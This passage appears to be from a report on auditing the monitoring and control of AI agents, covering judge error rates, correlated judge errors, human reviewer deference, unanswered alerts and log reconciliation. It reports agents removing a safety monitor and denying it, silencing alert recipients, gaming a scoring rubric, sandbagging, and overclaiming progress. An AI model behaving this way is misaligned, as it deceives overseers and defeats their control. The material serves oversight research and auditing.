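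The judge in the example is slightly better than that, since it errs on 3.5% of runs and the agents misbehave in 5.5%. For a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, Dorner and colleagues raise the limit to 2/ε, which is about 3.1 here and well above the actual ceiling of 1.63.

They also show that high agreement does not guarantee any savings. A judge that flagged 5.5% of runs at random would have the right flag rate and agree with the human labels on about 90% of runs, but its verdicts would be useless for the estimate.

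In the paper's experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the ceiling was below two, and often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on the choice of models. The way around the ceiling is to make judging much easier than doing the task. For example, a judge that can read the network log may need little skill to see that an agent contacted a forbidden server.

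### Stratifying when violations are rare

If only 50 of the 50,000 runs contain a violation, a random sample of 1,000 will contain one such run on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The auditor can improve on this by dividing the runs into groups, or strata, and labelling a larger share of the runs in the suspicious groups. The auditor then weights each labelled run by the number of runs it represents.

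Suppose the judge flags 200 runs. Another 1,000 look doubtful, because the filter's score was just below its threshold, a second judge objected, or the agent used administrator tools. The remaining 48,800 look ordinary. The auditor spends 1,000 labels as follows:

| Group | Runs | Labelled | Runs each label stands for | Violations found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
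| Doubtful | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Ordinary | 48,800 | 300 | 163 | 0 | 0 |

The judge caught 30 of an estimated 44 violations, or 68%. A plain random sample of the same size would probably have found one violation or none.

The last row is the weakest part of the estimate. Finding no violations in 300 runs is compatible with violations in up to 1% of the ordinary group, or nearly 500 runs. A single violation among those 300 would have added 163 to the estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the ordinary runs contain fewer than 20 violations, the auditor would need to label nearly 7,000 of them and find none. If nothing makes the missed violations look suspicious, no way of dividing up the runs avoids this much labeling.

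Outside records can reduce the number of ordinary runs that need human labels. If complete network logs show that 45,000 of the ordinary runs contacted nothing outside their assignments, nobody needs to label those runs for unauthorised access. The same 300 labels, spread over the remaining 3,800 runs, would put the upper bound on violations at about 38. This works only for kinds of violation that must leave a trace in the log.

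The auditor must fix the groups before seeing any labels, and every run must fall into a group. The grievance study's two dictionary-based groups leave out sentences with middling scores, so its claims about the whole population come only from a random draw or from samples reweighted to a stated population. A chain has a similar gap when a judge times out and returns no verdict.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two methods by also using the judge's verdicts within each group. But Dorner and colleagues found that, for leading models, ordinary stratified sampling would rarely need more than twice as many labels to do as well.

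### What a second judge adds when errors are shared

A company might prefer to buy a second judge instead of more labels. If two judges each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, only 1% of violations get past both. If the judges are identical, 10% do, and the second has added nothing. In between, when the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09r.

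Hossain and colleagues found heavily shared errors in three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Their errors in choosing the better of two chatbot answers had an average correlation of 0.56. If misses in monitoring were equally correlated, two judges with a 10% miss rate would both miss 6% of cases. Using models from different providers didn't help much. Across all six leading models tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

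The same study found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which suggests using a small model as the second judge. If the first judge misses 10% of violations and the small model misses 34%, roughly the error rate of the open-weight judges in the study, a correlation of 0.07 means that both miss about 4.4% of violations. That is fewer than two strong judges would miss together. However, adding the small model produces more false alarms, and correlations from chatbot comparisons may not carry over to agent logs.

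Older measurements also support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models overlap more in their mistakes. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

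Large panels therefore contain less evidence than their size suggests. Under a standard formula, n judges with an average error correlation r are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2, so the additional judges added almost no evidence. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures evidence and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

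A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority did not always choose the correct answer. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

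An auditor can measure how many violations both judges miss by running the second judge on the same labelled sample. Suppose the first judge misses 25 of the 55 violations and the second misses 20. If their errors were independent, both would miss about nine of the same violations. If both miss 17, the pair lets through nearly twice as many as expected, and the company should use the measured number.

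### Records the agent did not write

Labeling takes a lot of work, partly because a person has to figure out what happened from a transcript. Other systems have often already recorded it. The credential service records which keys the agent used, the firewall logs its connections, and version control shows which files changed. The auditor can match these records to the chain's verdicts by session and time. If the chain passed a run in which the firewall logged a forbidden connection, that run is a miss, and the auditor can find it without sampling.

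*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compares three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's changes to a product. The agent repeatedly changed the product to improve its results with simulated users. The researchers kept the agent and its tools fixed and varied only what decided whether to keep each change. In the first version, the agent judged itself. In the second, a strong judge read the full product text, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, a separate program used the simulated users' measured response. Container and network barriers, which the researchers tested on every run, kept the agent from accessing those measurements.

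The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. The strong judge did not solve this, since 44% of the changes it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The loop that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted later changes that made the result worse, and so lost 19% of the best result it had reached.

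In the control task, the most informative part of the study, anyone could check success from the product itself, and the same judge accepted no failures as progress. So the judge seems to have erred in the main task because it could not see the result, not because it reasoned badly. The study is a pilot with simulated users and has yet to cover other models and tasks.

A record can still mislead if a process improves a number without improving what the number is meant to measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model, the judge, rated code quality from 1 to 5, and another rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model once replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for every item. Because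 a constant 3 was closer to the average reference score than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the empty instructions as an improvement.

A judge that always answers 3 cannot tell good code from bad. The average error hid this problem, but the correlation with the reference scores would have revealed it. In response, Wahi put mechanical checks above the language model that approves changes, so that a failed check blocks a change even if the model approves it. A rule that rejects any output without a rating would have prevented this failure. His paper is a field report on one set of systems, mostly with single runs, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

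### Making the judge answer first

Some questions can't be answered from a log, so the judge has to reason. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures how much the answer under review influences that reasoning. Judges had to accept or reject a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem without a reference solution, and the auditor compared their verdicts with an answer key they never saw. In the main test, which used 1,319 problems and unusually convincing wrong answers, the judge approved 94% of the answers, although only 20% matched the key.

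The judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to work out the solution and compare it with the proposed answer. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut false approvals to 1.2%, even though the proposed answer remained in view. A panel of three judges from different model families was much less effective, approving 55% of the wrong answers even though all three judges had to agree.

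A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only an exact match can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false approval rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. If an auditor finds that a judge approves wrong answers more often than it gets the problems wrong alone, as with 71.9% against 7%, the judge has not been working independently.

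In a chain of monitors, the judge would similarly use the raw logs to list the servers the agent contacted before reading the agent's summary. A program can then compare the judge's list with the one in the summary. This method works less well for questions without a single right answer, and the bound offers little protection when the judge is weak. A judge that solves only 40% of the problems could approve up to 60% of the wrong answers.

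Zhou's arithmetic also shows that a judge can be unreliable even when the discrepancy is small. The judge's approval rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of outputs that are wrong. If 5.5% of an agent's runs contain violations, a judge that approves every run misses every violation but overstates the share of clean runs by only 5.5 points.

### Whether one model's approval adds anything to another's claim

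Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a judge's verdict in common designs isn't evidence at all, whereas everything so far has treated it as weak evidence that can be improved through measurement. They say a claim has warrant when a chain of admissible inferences connects it to observations. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds new observations, or new inference rules that someone has externally established to be correct. Semantic laundering happens when a weakly supported claim gains a higher status by passing through a trusted interface, without any such step.

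In the paper's example, one agent concludes that "Task X should be prioritized". A second agent, also a language model, replies that the analysis is correct. The software then changes the claim's status to "validated", although nobody has examined any new evidence.

The paper also presents a theorem about circular justification. The theorem assumes that the system treats agent and tool outputs as the same kind of statement, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets model-generated statements affect the status of other statements. Under these assumptions, models help certify their own claims. A more capable judge doesn't change this, because the fault is in how the system classifies the judge's output. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover systems that keep agent and tool outputs separate. Under the paper's proposal, database queries, sensor readings and plain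 computations on their results can count as observations, but a language model's output never can.

An imperfect check can still change how likely a claim is to be true. In the labelled sample, 5.5% of all runs contained a violation, compared with 2.6% (25 of 960) of the runs that the judge passed. So learning that the judge passed a run roughly halves the chance that it contains a violation. Doctors use blood tests in the same way, although the tests are fallible and give only indirect evidence of disease.

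A second approval adds less the more the judges' errors overlap. Suppose the second judge, which misses 20 violations, also passes 925 of the 935 harmless runs that the first judge passed. If the two judges shared only the nine misses that independence predicts, about 1% of the runs passed by both would contain a violation. If they shared 17 misses, the figure would be 1.8%. If the second judge were a copy of the first, the figure would stay at 2.6%, and the laundering argument holds exactly only in that case.

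How much a judge adds also depends on whether it can compare a claim with its source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three judges look for claims that contradicted a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5. Without the source, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, only slightly better than guessing. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The differences between cheap and expensive judges were small by comparison.

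Acting on feedback from the first kind of judge can make answers worse. In another experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers to instructions with several requirements, and a program checked the results. The model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it met 70%. It met 87% when told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when given a correct list of the failed requirements. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the company Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before running their experiments and report that only 32 of the 81 they tested were met, so their measurements deserve more trust than their theory.

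The reply seems right that approval can be evidence, but the laundering argument is right about why a company should not assume that it is. The company could see the fall from 5.5% to 2.6% only because people had labelled 1,000 runs. Without those labels, it would not have known how much weight to give an approval. That weight also changes when agents learn which behaviour the judge accepts, so the company needs to keep renewing the labels. By the laundering argument's own definition, a judge that reads a firewall log the agent never saw adds new observations, so its verdict deserves more weight than that of the second judge in the earlier example, which read only the session judge's written reasons and added none.

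A company's software should store each verdict with the evidence behind it, so that "no violation, according to a judge that read the agent's summary" and "no violation, according to the firewall log" don't both appear as the same green tick.

### When the people disagree

Human labels contain errors too, and these distort results more when violations are rare. Suppose labellers wrongly report a violation in 1% of harmless runs. In the sample of 1,000, that would produce about nine false violations, so more than a third of the judge's 25 apparent misses could be labelling errors. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, labellers would report about ten false violations for every real one. In the stratified sample, one wrong label among the ordinary runs would add 163 false violations to the estimate.

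Having a second person label every run independently shows how often this might occur. If that is too expensive, the auditor can recheck the runs on which the first person and the judge disagree, but should also recheck a random share of the runs on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it removes labels that count against the judge and leaves in place any violation that both the person and the judge overlooked.

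Some disputes remain after careful review. If labellers cannot settle 8 of the 25 apparent misses, the result should be reported as a range. The rate is 5.5% if the disputed runs count as violations and 4.7% if they count as harmless. Both figures also have sampling error.

Disagreement of this kind isn't always a mistake. Li and colleagues used sentence pairs that many people had labeled, and treated the spread of human opinion as the target instead of a single correct answer. The combined votes of the 32 judges reproduced that spread about as closely as the labels of two to four randomly chosen people did. This also casts some doubt on measurements of shared errors that use a single answer key, because it may be too harsh to call an answer a shared error when all the judges chose it but 40% of people did too.

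A chain that stops work can't leave the question open in this way, because the credential service either revokes the keys or doesn't. If experienced engineers disagree about whether an agent may read a colleague's unprotected files, collecting more labels won't settle it. Somebody with authority over the rules has to decide, and the auditor should then have people relabel the affected runs under the new rule.

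The auditor also needs to find out where labels described as human came from. Wahi discloses that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in his benchmark, and that a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. In another of his suites, one corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules to make the system agree with that label.

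## Testing the people who receive the alerts

In the earlier calculation of how many violations end in a stop, the duty officer acted in time on 70% of confirmed alerts. An organisation chart can't supply that figure, because it shows who has the job but not whether they can do it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe how poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

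### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time for each alert, information that doesn't come from the chain, authority to stop the work, and a record of having used it. An auditor can test all four:

| Condition | Test | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Send planted alerts at random hours, including nights and weekends | Share decided within the time limit, and minutes spent on each |
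| Independent information | Plant cases where the chain's summary contradicts the raw logs | Share where the reviewer follows the logs |
| Authority | Plant a violation in a job that looks important | Share of stops that need nobody else's approval and stay in force |
| Record | Compare past stops with the real violations among past alerts | Share of real violations that led to a stop |

A company that measures response times only during office hours will miss the delays at night and on weekends. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to people work only in office hours, and that they are off for internal Codex traffic. It also describes human review at Anthropic as slow. A 40-hour week covers 24% of all hours, so if agents work around the clock, about three in four alerts arrive when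 nobody is on duty. An alert that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday waits 64 hours until work starts at 9 a.m. on Monday.

For the authority test, the planted job should look like an important one, such as a training run with a deadline, because an officer who may stop only unimportant jobs has little authority. The auditor notes whether the officer called a manager before stopping the job, and whether anyone restarted it afterwards.

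The auditor should compare the number of runs the officer stopped with the number of real alerts they received. Suppose the officer received 600 alerts last year and stopped one run. If a labelled sample suggests that 2% of the alerts were real, there were about 12 violations to stop, so the officer stopped at most one in twelve. An officer who has never received a real alert has no record of responding to one, so the auditor can only test them with planted alerts. The auditor should also ask what happened to the last person who stopped a run by mistake, because their colleagues will remember it when deciding whether to stop a run themselves.

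### How many of the alerts are real

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation. If the chain catches 98% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs, it raises 98 real alerts and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of the alerts are real. Reviewing all 5,093 at five minutes each takes 424 hours. If the runs all come from one week, that is full-time work for nearly eleven people.

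These rates are close to published ones. In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is scored. The report was based on a pilot study published that October, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

Hall and Thompson reran tests that METR had designed a year earlier. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, of which contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690. Hall and Thompson gave transcripts to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and to the newer GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with METR's prompt almost unchanged. Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused the work. Hall and Thompson also added a second set of transcripts, showing risky behaviour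 by agents working for real users.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking in METR's data and around 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent deliberately underperforms. OpenTools reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. METR's own best monitors had caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

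The 98% is probably based on few cases, since MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. Two misses in 103 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 94%. The sandbagging figure has a different weakness, because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. METR cautions that such examples are often obvious.

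The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common violations are. In the human-reviewed part of MALT, 1,676 runs showed some misbehaviour and 1,014 were harmless. If a monitor caught 98% of the misbehaving runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, about 97% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1.9% in the example. But METR says the frequencies in MALT are not a meaningful measure of how often agents misbehave.

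*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, is a better guide. Around 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and a similar share contained a severe case of overselling success. If 2% of the 100,000 runs were violations, 29% of the alerts would be real, but reviewing them would take even longer, about 570 hours. OpenTools mentions 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, that ratio would mean about 3.3% of runs were violations.

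A company can raise its threshold to get fewer alerts, but it will also catch fewer violations. Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, gives one audit per 10,000 actions as one realistic budget for human review. The harmless runs in its experiment averaged 41 actions, so the budget would allow 410 audits for 100,000 such runs, about a twelfth of the alerts in the example.

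Redwood also found a regularity that helps a company choose its threshold. When the false-alarm rate is low, plotting it against the detection rate gives roughly a straight line, provided that both are on the scale log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the chain catches 98% of violations at a 5% false-alarm rate and 92% at 1%. Extending the line to 0.1% gives a detection rate of about 60%. For the original 100 violations in 100,000 runs, the choice is then:

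| False-alarm rate | Violations caught | Alerts | Share that are real | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 5,093 | 1.9% | 424 |
| 1% | 92 | 1,091 | 8.4% | 91 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 160 | 38% | 13 |

Redwood counted false alarms per action, not per run, so the last row is only an illustration. A company should measure detection at the threshold it actually uses. Still, the table shows why a detection rate means little unless the number of alerts is also reported. The strictest setting loses 38 violations, but it produces only 160 alerts, so the original 424 hours would allow more than two and a half hours for each.

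Specialised monitors may offer a better trade-off. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports on detectors for shortcuts that models take when writing code. One detector caught 98% of these shortcuts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Another caught 92% overall, but only 71% where the agent could edit the tests.

### What the reviewer reads

More time helps reviewers only if they have useful evidence to read, and asking the agent is not enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that removed a safety monitor while copying code. When the user asked about the monitor, the agent denied removing it.

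A summary by another model is better, but it may leave out a lot. *How good are slop vestigators* tested AI investigators, and the best model averaged 51.5% on a score that mostly measured how many of the findings its report covered. When METR used AI to help investigate the Hugging Face breach, its staff noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Hall and Thompson repeat this warning. A duty officer who reads only another model's summary may mistake a repetition of the agent's account for independent confirmation of it.

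Even people with the complete record can fail. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the human auditors were machine-learning researchers who had about 90 minutes per case, all the code and logs, a coding assistant and an audit report written by AI. They still struggled to catch sabotage. Ninety minutes is eighteen times what the example allows, and at that pace the 5,093 alerts would take about 7,640 hours.

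It is unclear whether reviewers should see the agent's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has published the number of cases or explained why the miss rate rose. METR, however, found access to reasoning essential for detecting sandbagging. Perhaps the agents in METR's data tended to write their plans down because they had been told to sabotage, while the reasoning in the British test made violations look justified.

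Both results concern models, and people may react differently. As a precaution, the reviewer can look at the actions and the outside records before reading the reasoning. The auditor can check the access logs to see whether this happens. If a reviewer decided 300 alerts last month and opened the network log for six of them, the other 294 decisions probably relied on what the chain supplied.

### Why people defer to automated advice

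The concern that people stop checking a machine that is usually right is much older than AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does on its own, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects her argument and later research to people who supervise agents.

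The judgement of people who receive alerts can fail in several ways. With automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with the first verdict they see, which is the reason for hiding verdicts from labellers. Repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Studies of experienced developers who supervise coding agents found that they assumed an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Expertise offers limited protection, since experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field.

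Mitchell and colleagues also point to a possible feedback loop. Developers train models on human feedback, so if reviewers approve things they haven't checked, training may reinforce behaviour that nobody would have approved after checking it.

Their paper argues for a position and draws on other people's experiments, many of them about chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation. It suggests that people who review alerts are likely to defer to the chain, but it gives no rate that a company could apply to its own duty officer. Officers may also trust the chain too little, since an officer who sees that 98% of alerts are false may learn to dismiss them all. The auditor therefore has to measure both how often officers wrongly accept the chain's advice and how often they wrongly dismiss it.

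### Measuring deference

One test has reviewers record a judgement before they see the chain's verdict, and then lets them change it. Suppose they do this for 200 planted cases, and the chain is right about 160 of them:

| | Chain right (160 cases) | Chain wrong (40 cases) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right before seeing the verdict | 128 | 30 | 79% |
| Reviewers right after seeing it | 154 | 12 | 83% |

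Seeing the verdict raised the reviewers' overall accuracy from 79% to 83%, and a company could honestly report that improvement. But the share of the chain's 40 errors that they caught fell from 75% (30 errors) to 30% (12 errors). The fall matters more than the improvement because the company employs the reviewers to catch the chain's errors. A simple remedy in this case is to have the software hide the verdict until the reviewer has committed to an answer, and send any disagreement to a second person.

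The auditor can test reviewers under normal working conditions by reversing some verdicts. Reviewers see 60 planted violations, 30 with the correct verdict and 30 with a verdict of "no violation" and reasons rewritten to match. If they stop 27 of the correctly labeled violations and 12 of the others, the reversal alone lowered the rate by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 71. The same test with harmless sessions shows whether a false "violation" verdict leads reviewers to stop legitimate work. The auditor should reverse verdicts only on planted sessions, so that the test doesn't let a real violation through, and should tell the staff that reversals happen without saying when.

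A third test needs no planted cases, only an approval rate and an error rate. Suppose a judge recommends which paused sessions may safely resume, and blind labels show that 10% of its recommendations are wrong. If the officer approves 995 of 1,000, then about 100 were wrong and the officer rejected five. Even if all five rejections were correct, the officer caught only 5% of the errors. In general, the share of errors that a reviewer catches can't exceed

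(1 − approval rate) / error rate.

A low approval rate is much weaker evidence, because an officer who rejects 10% may be rejecting the wrong ones. Plain accuracy is as poor a measure for officers as it is for judges, since an officer who dismissed all 5,093 alerts unread would be right 98% of the time.

### When nobody answers

A company's default on silence can be to let the run continue, hold it until somebody looks, or terminate it. Suppose an alert arrives in the evening and the next person comes in eight hours later. Holding a run costs $50 an hour in delay and idle machines, terminating it destroys work worth $2,000, and a violation that continues does $100,000 of damage on average. All of these amounts are invented. If 1.9% of alerts are real, the expected costs are:

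| Default on silence | Harmless run | Violation | Expected cost per unanswered alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | No cost | $100,000 | $1,920 |
| Hold for eight hours | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Terminate | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Holding is by far the cheapest option here. Continuing would be cheaper only if the average violation did less than about $21,000 of damage, which might be true of an agent that can only edit drafts. Terminating becomes cheaper than holding when the wait is long. Holding over a 64-hour weekend costs $3,200, so the company might hold runs for a set time and then terminate them.

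The calculation assumes that a held run can do no harm. Holding may achieve little if another agent can restart the run, or if the run has already left a program running elsewhere. But a hold preserves the agent's memory and files for whoever investigates, and termination may destroy them. The 1.9% may also be too low for unanswered alerts, since an agent that knows the office hours can act outside them. An average of $100,000 could include a small chance of a loss that the company wouldn't survive, in which case it shouldn't choose by the average.

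A company may not know its own default. In another case that Help Net Security describes, an OpenAI agent was instructed not to post messages in Slack and concluded that this included safety alerts. Its subagent emptied the lists of people who received the alerts. The monitor kept recording findings that no person saw, and nothing stopped the run automatically, so the default in practice was to continue. OpenAI pages its security team at once only for cases at its highest severity level, and it rated neither this case nor the removed monitor that high.

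The auditor can plant a violation, arrange for nobody to answer the alert, and use the scripted agent's requests to the auditor's server to see what happens to the run and when. The auditor should then repeat the test with an empty recipient list, because software may treat an alert with no recipients as delivered and so never start any countdown to a hold.

### Too slow to rely on, or too many needless stops

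The results so far could support an argument for taking people out of the decision to stop. People are absent for most of the week, they tire, and they rely on the verdicts they are supposed to check. Even OpenAI's 30 minutes is a long time for a fast agent. On this argument, if a chain catches 98% of violations, its verdicts should stop the work directly.

The usual reply is that terminating every flagged run would end too many harmless ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would end 4,995 harmless runs to stop 98 violations. With the invented costs above, that destroys about $10 million of legitimate work to prevent $9.8 million of damage. Staff who keep losing work will ask for exemptions, raise thresholds or switch the mechanism off, each time with good reason.

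Exempting even a small share of runs can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. In the table of thresholds, the more sensitive 5% setting catches 98 violations and the 1% setting catches 92. If violations are spread evenly over the work and staff exempt just over 6% of runs from the 5% setting, it catches no more violations than the 1% setting but still raises more than four times as many alerts.

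The reply is strong against automatic termination but much weaker against an automatic hold. Holding each of the 5,093 flagged runs for an hour while a person reviews it would cost about $255,000. The reviewer has to be a person, because if another model could release runs, the chain could cancel its own stop. Automatic stopping therefore removes the danger of a slow response, but someone still has to do the 424 hours of reading, and engineers are now waiting for the results. If the company doesn't provide those hours, there will be more pressure than before to release runs unread.

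It seems sensible to make stops automatic first where false alarms are rare and the facts come from an outside record, such as a firewall log that shows a forbidden connection. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI plans a similarly clear-cut rule under which it will require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and automatically terminate workloads that fall short. The auditor can also measure whether staff tolerate a stopping mechanism by asking for the number of needless stops each week and a dated list of exemptions, with the share of runs that each exemption removes from the chain.

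### What recent frameworks require

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework partly in response to laws that require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so somebody must assign it to particular people and train them for it. Those people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so they need enough understanding to see when action is needed and the power to take it. Under the framework, they also need suitable technology and organisation, including enough time and clear responsibilities.

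It separates at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight means correcting or halting individual outputs, as the duty officer does. Systemic oversight uses results from many cases to redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. If a company employs only a duty officer, it has nobody to notice that the same false alarm has recurred 400 times.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three increasingly demanding ways to do this, all of which an auditor can measure with planted cases. The first is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails, measured by the share of failures in which they do so in time. The second is error detection, measured by the share of the chain's errors that the reviewer catches. The third is synergy, where people and AI together do better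 than either alone. In the test with 200 cases, the chain was right 80% of the time, the reviewers 79% and the combination 83%. That is a small synergy, but the reviewers had lost most of their ability to catch the chain's errors, so no single measure is enough.

The reduction in harm itself is much harder to measure. If a company has one serious violation every two years, it would take decades to show that its reviewers had halved that rate. Planted cases are a substitute, with the limits already described. The framework also lists motivation, but a test can show at most how people behave when they might be under test.

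Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies that an auditor can measure: interfaces that slow people down at important decisions, training in the signs of fatigue, rotation between duties, and practice that maintains expertise. The auditor can compare catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift to see whether rotation comes soon enough. To test their expertise, reviewers can investigate a few planted cases each quarter without AI assistance. If their unassisted results decline from quarter to quarter while their assisted results hold steady, they are becoming dependent on the chain they are supposed to check.

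A company that gets poor results can reduce the number of alerts instead of hiring more reviewers. Zhu and Cai propose expanding what agents may do only where the evidence supports failure detection, safe recovery and calibrated human control, among other things. If a company's staff can properly examine 160 alerts a week but its agents generate 1,091, it could therefore run fewer agents or remove the permissions that cause most of the alerts.

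## Records that an outsider can check without trusting the monitors

Planted cases show how a chain behaves during a test. To learn how it behaved at other times, the auditor has to rely on records, many of which the chain itself wrote. These records are more trustworthy if a second party kept its own account of the same events, or if nobody could have changed them after they were written.

### Tracing forward and backward

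In forward tracing, the auditor draws a random sample of adverse verdicts from the log and notes who received each one and when, what that person or program did, whether the session lost its access keys, and whether anyone restarted it. If the session ran to its normal end although nobody with authority had dismissed the verdict, the link between verdict and enforcement failed.

In backward tracing, the auditor starts from the enforcement point, draws a random sample of stops from the job scheduler's log, and looks for the cause of each. A monitor's verdict may have caused the stop, but so may an engineer who noticed an odd bill or a session that ran out of memory.

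Tracing forward from verdicts to stops reveals different failures than tracing back from stops to verdicts. Suppose a chain issues 1,000 severe verdicts and staff act on only ten, stopping a session each time. An outsider who traces back from the ten stops will find a verdict behind each one but miss the 990 that staff ignored. Now suppose the chain issues only ten severe verdicts, all of which lead to a stop, and staff stop another 90 sessions by hand because the chain missed the violations. An outsider who traces forward from the ten verdicts will find a stop for each one but miss the other 90 sessions. Financial auditors also work in both directions, from invoices to the accounts to find omitted transactions and from the accounts to invoices to find invented ones.

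If a violation led to no verdict and no stop, neither log will show it, so the auditor still needs the blind labels to find it.

### Reconciling two logs

If both logs use the same session identifiers, a program can match every entry, so the auditor doesn't need to sample. Suppose the monitoring team's log lists 200 severe verdicts for the past quarter, and the log from the job scheduler, which another team runs, lists 150 terminations. If 120 of those terminations followed a severe verdict on the same session, then 80 verdicts have no matching termination and 30 terminations have no matching verdict.

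It is tempting to report that the chain stops 60% of what it flags. But the auditor has to look into the 80 unmatched verdicts first, and might find this:

| What happened after the verdict | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| The duty officer examined the session and dismissed the verdict in writing | 25 |
| The verdict repeated an earlier one on a session that the scheduler terminated | 15 |
| The credential service revoked the keys, and the session ended by itself | 12 |
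| The session finished before anybody acted | 10 |
| No trace of any response | 18 |

Because 15 verdicts were repeats, the 200 verdicts cover only 185 sessions. The chain stopped 132 of these sessions, or 71%. In 28 sessions, or 15%, it reported a severe violation and nobody stopped or cleared the session. Checking whether the other 25 sessions were rightly dismissed also requires labels.

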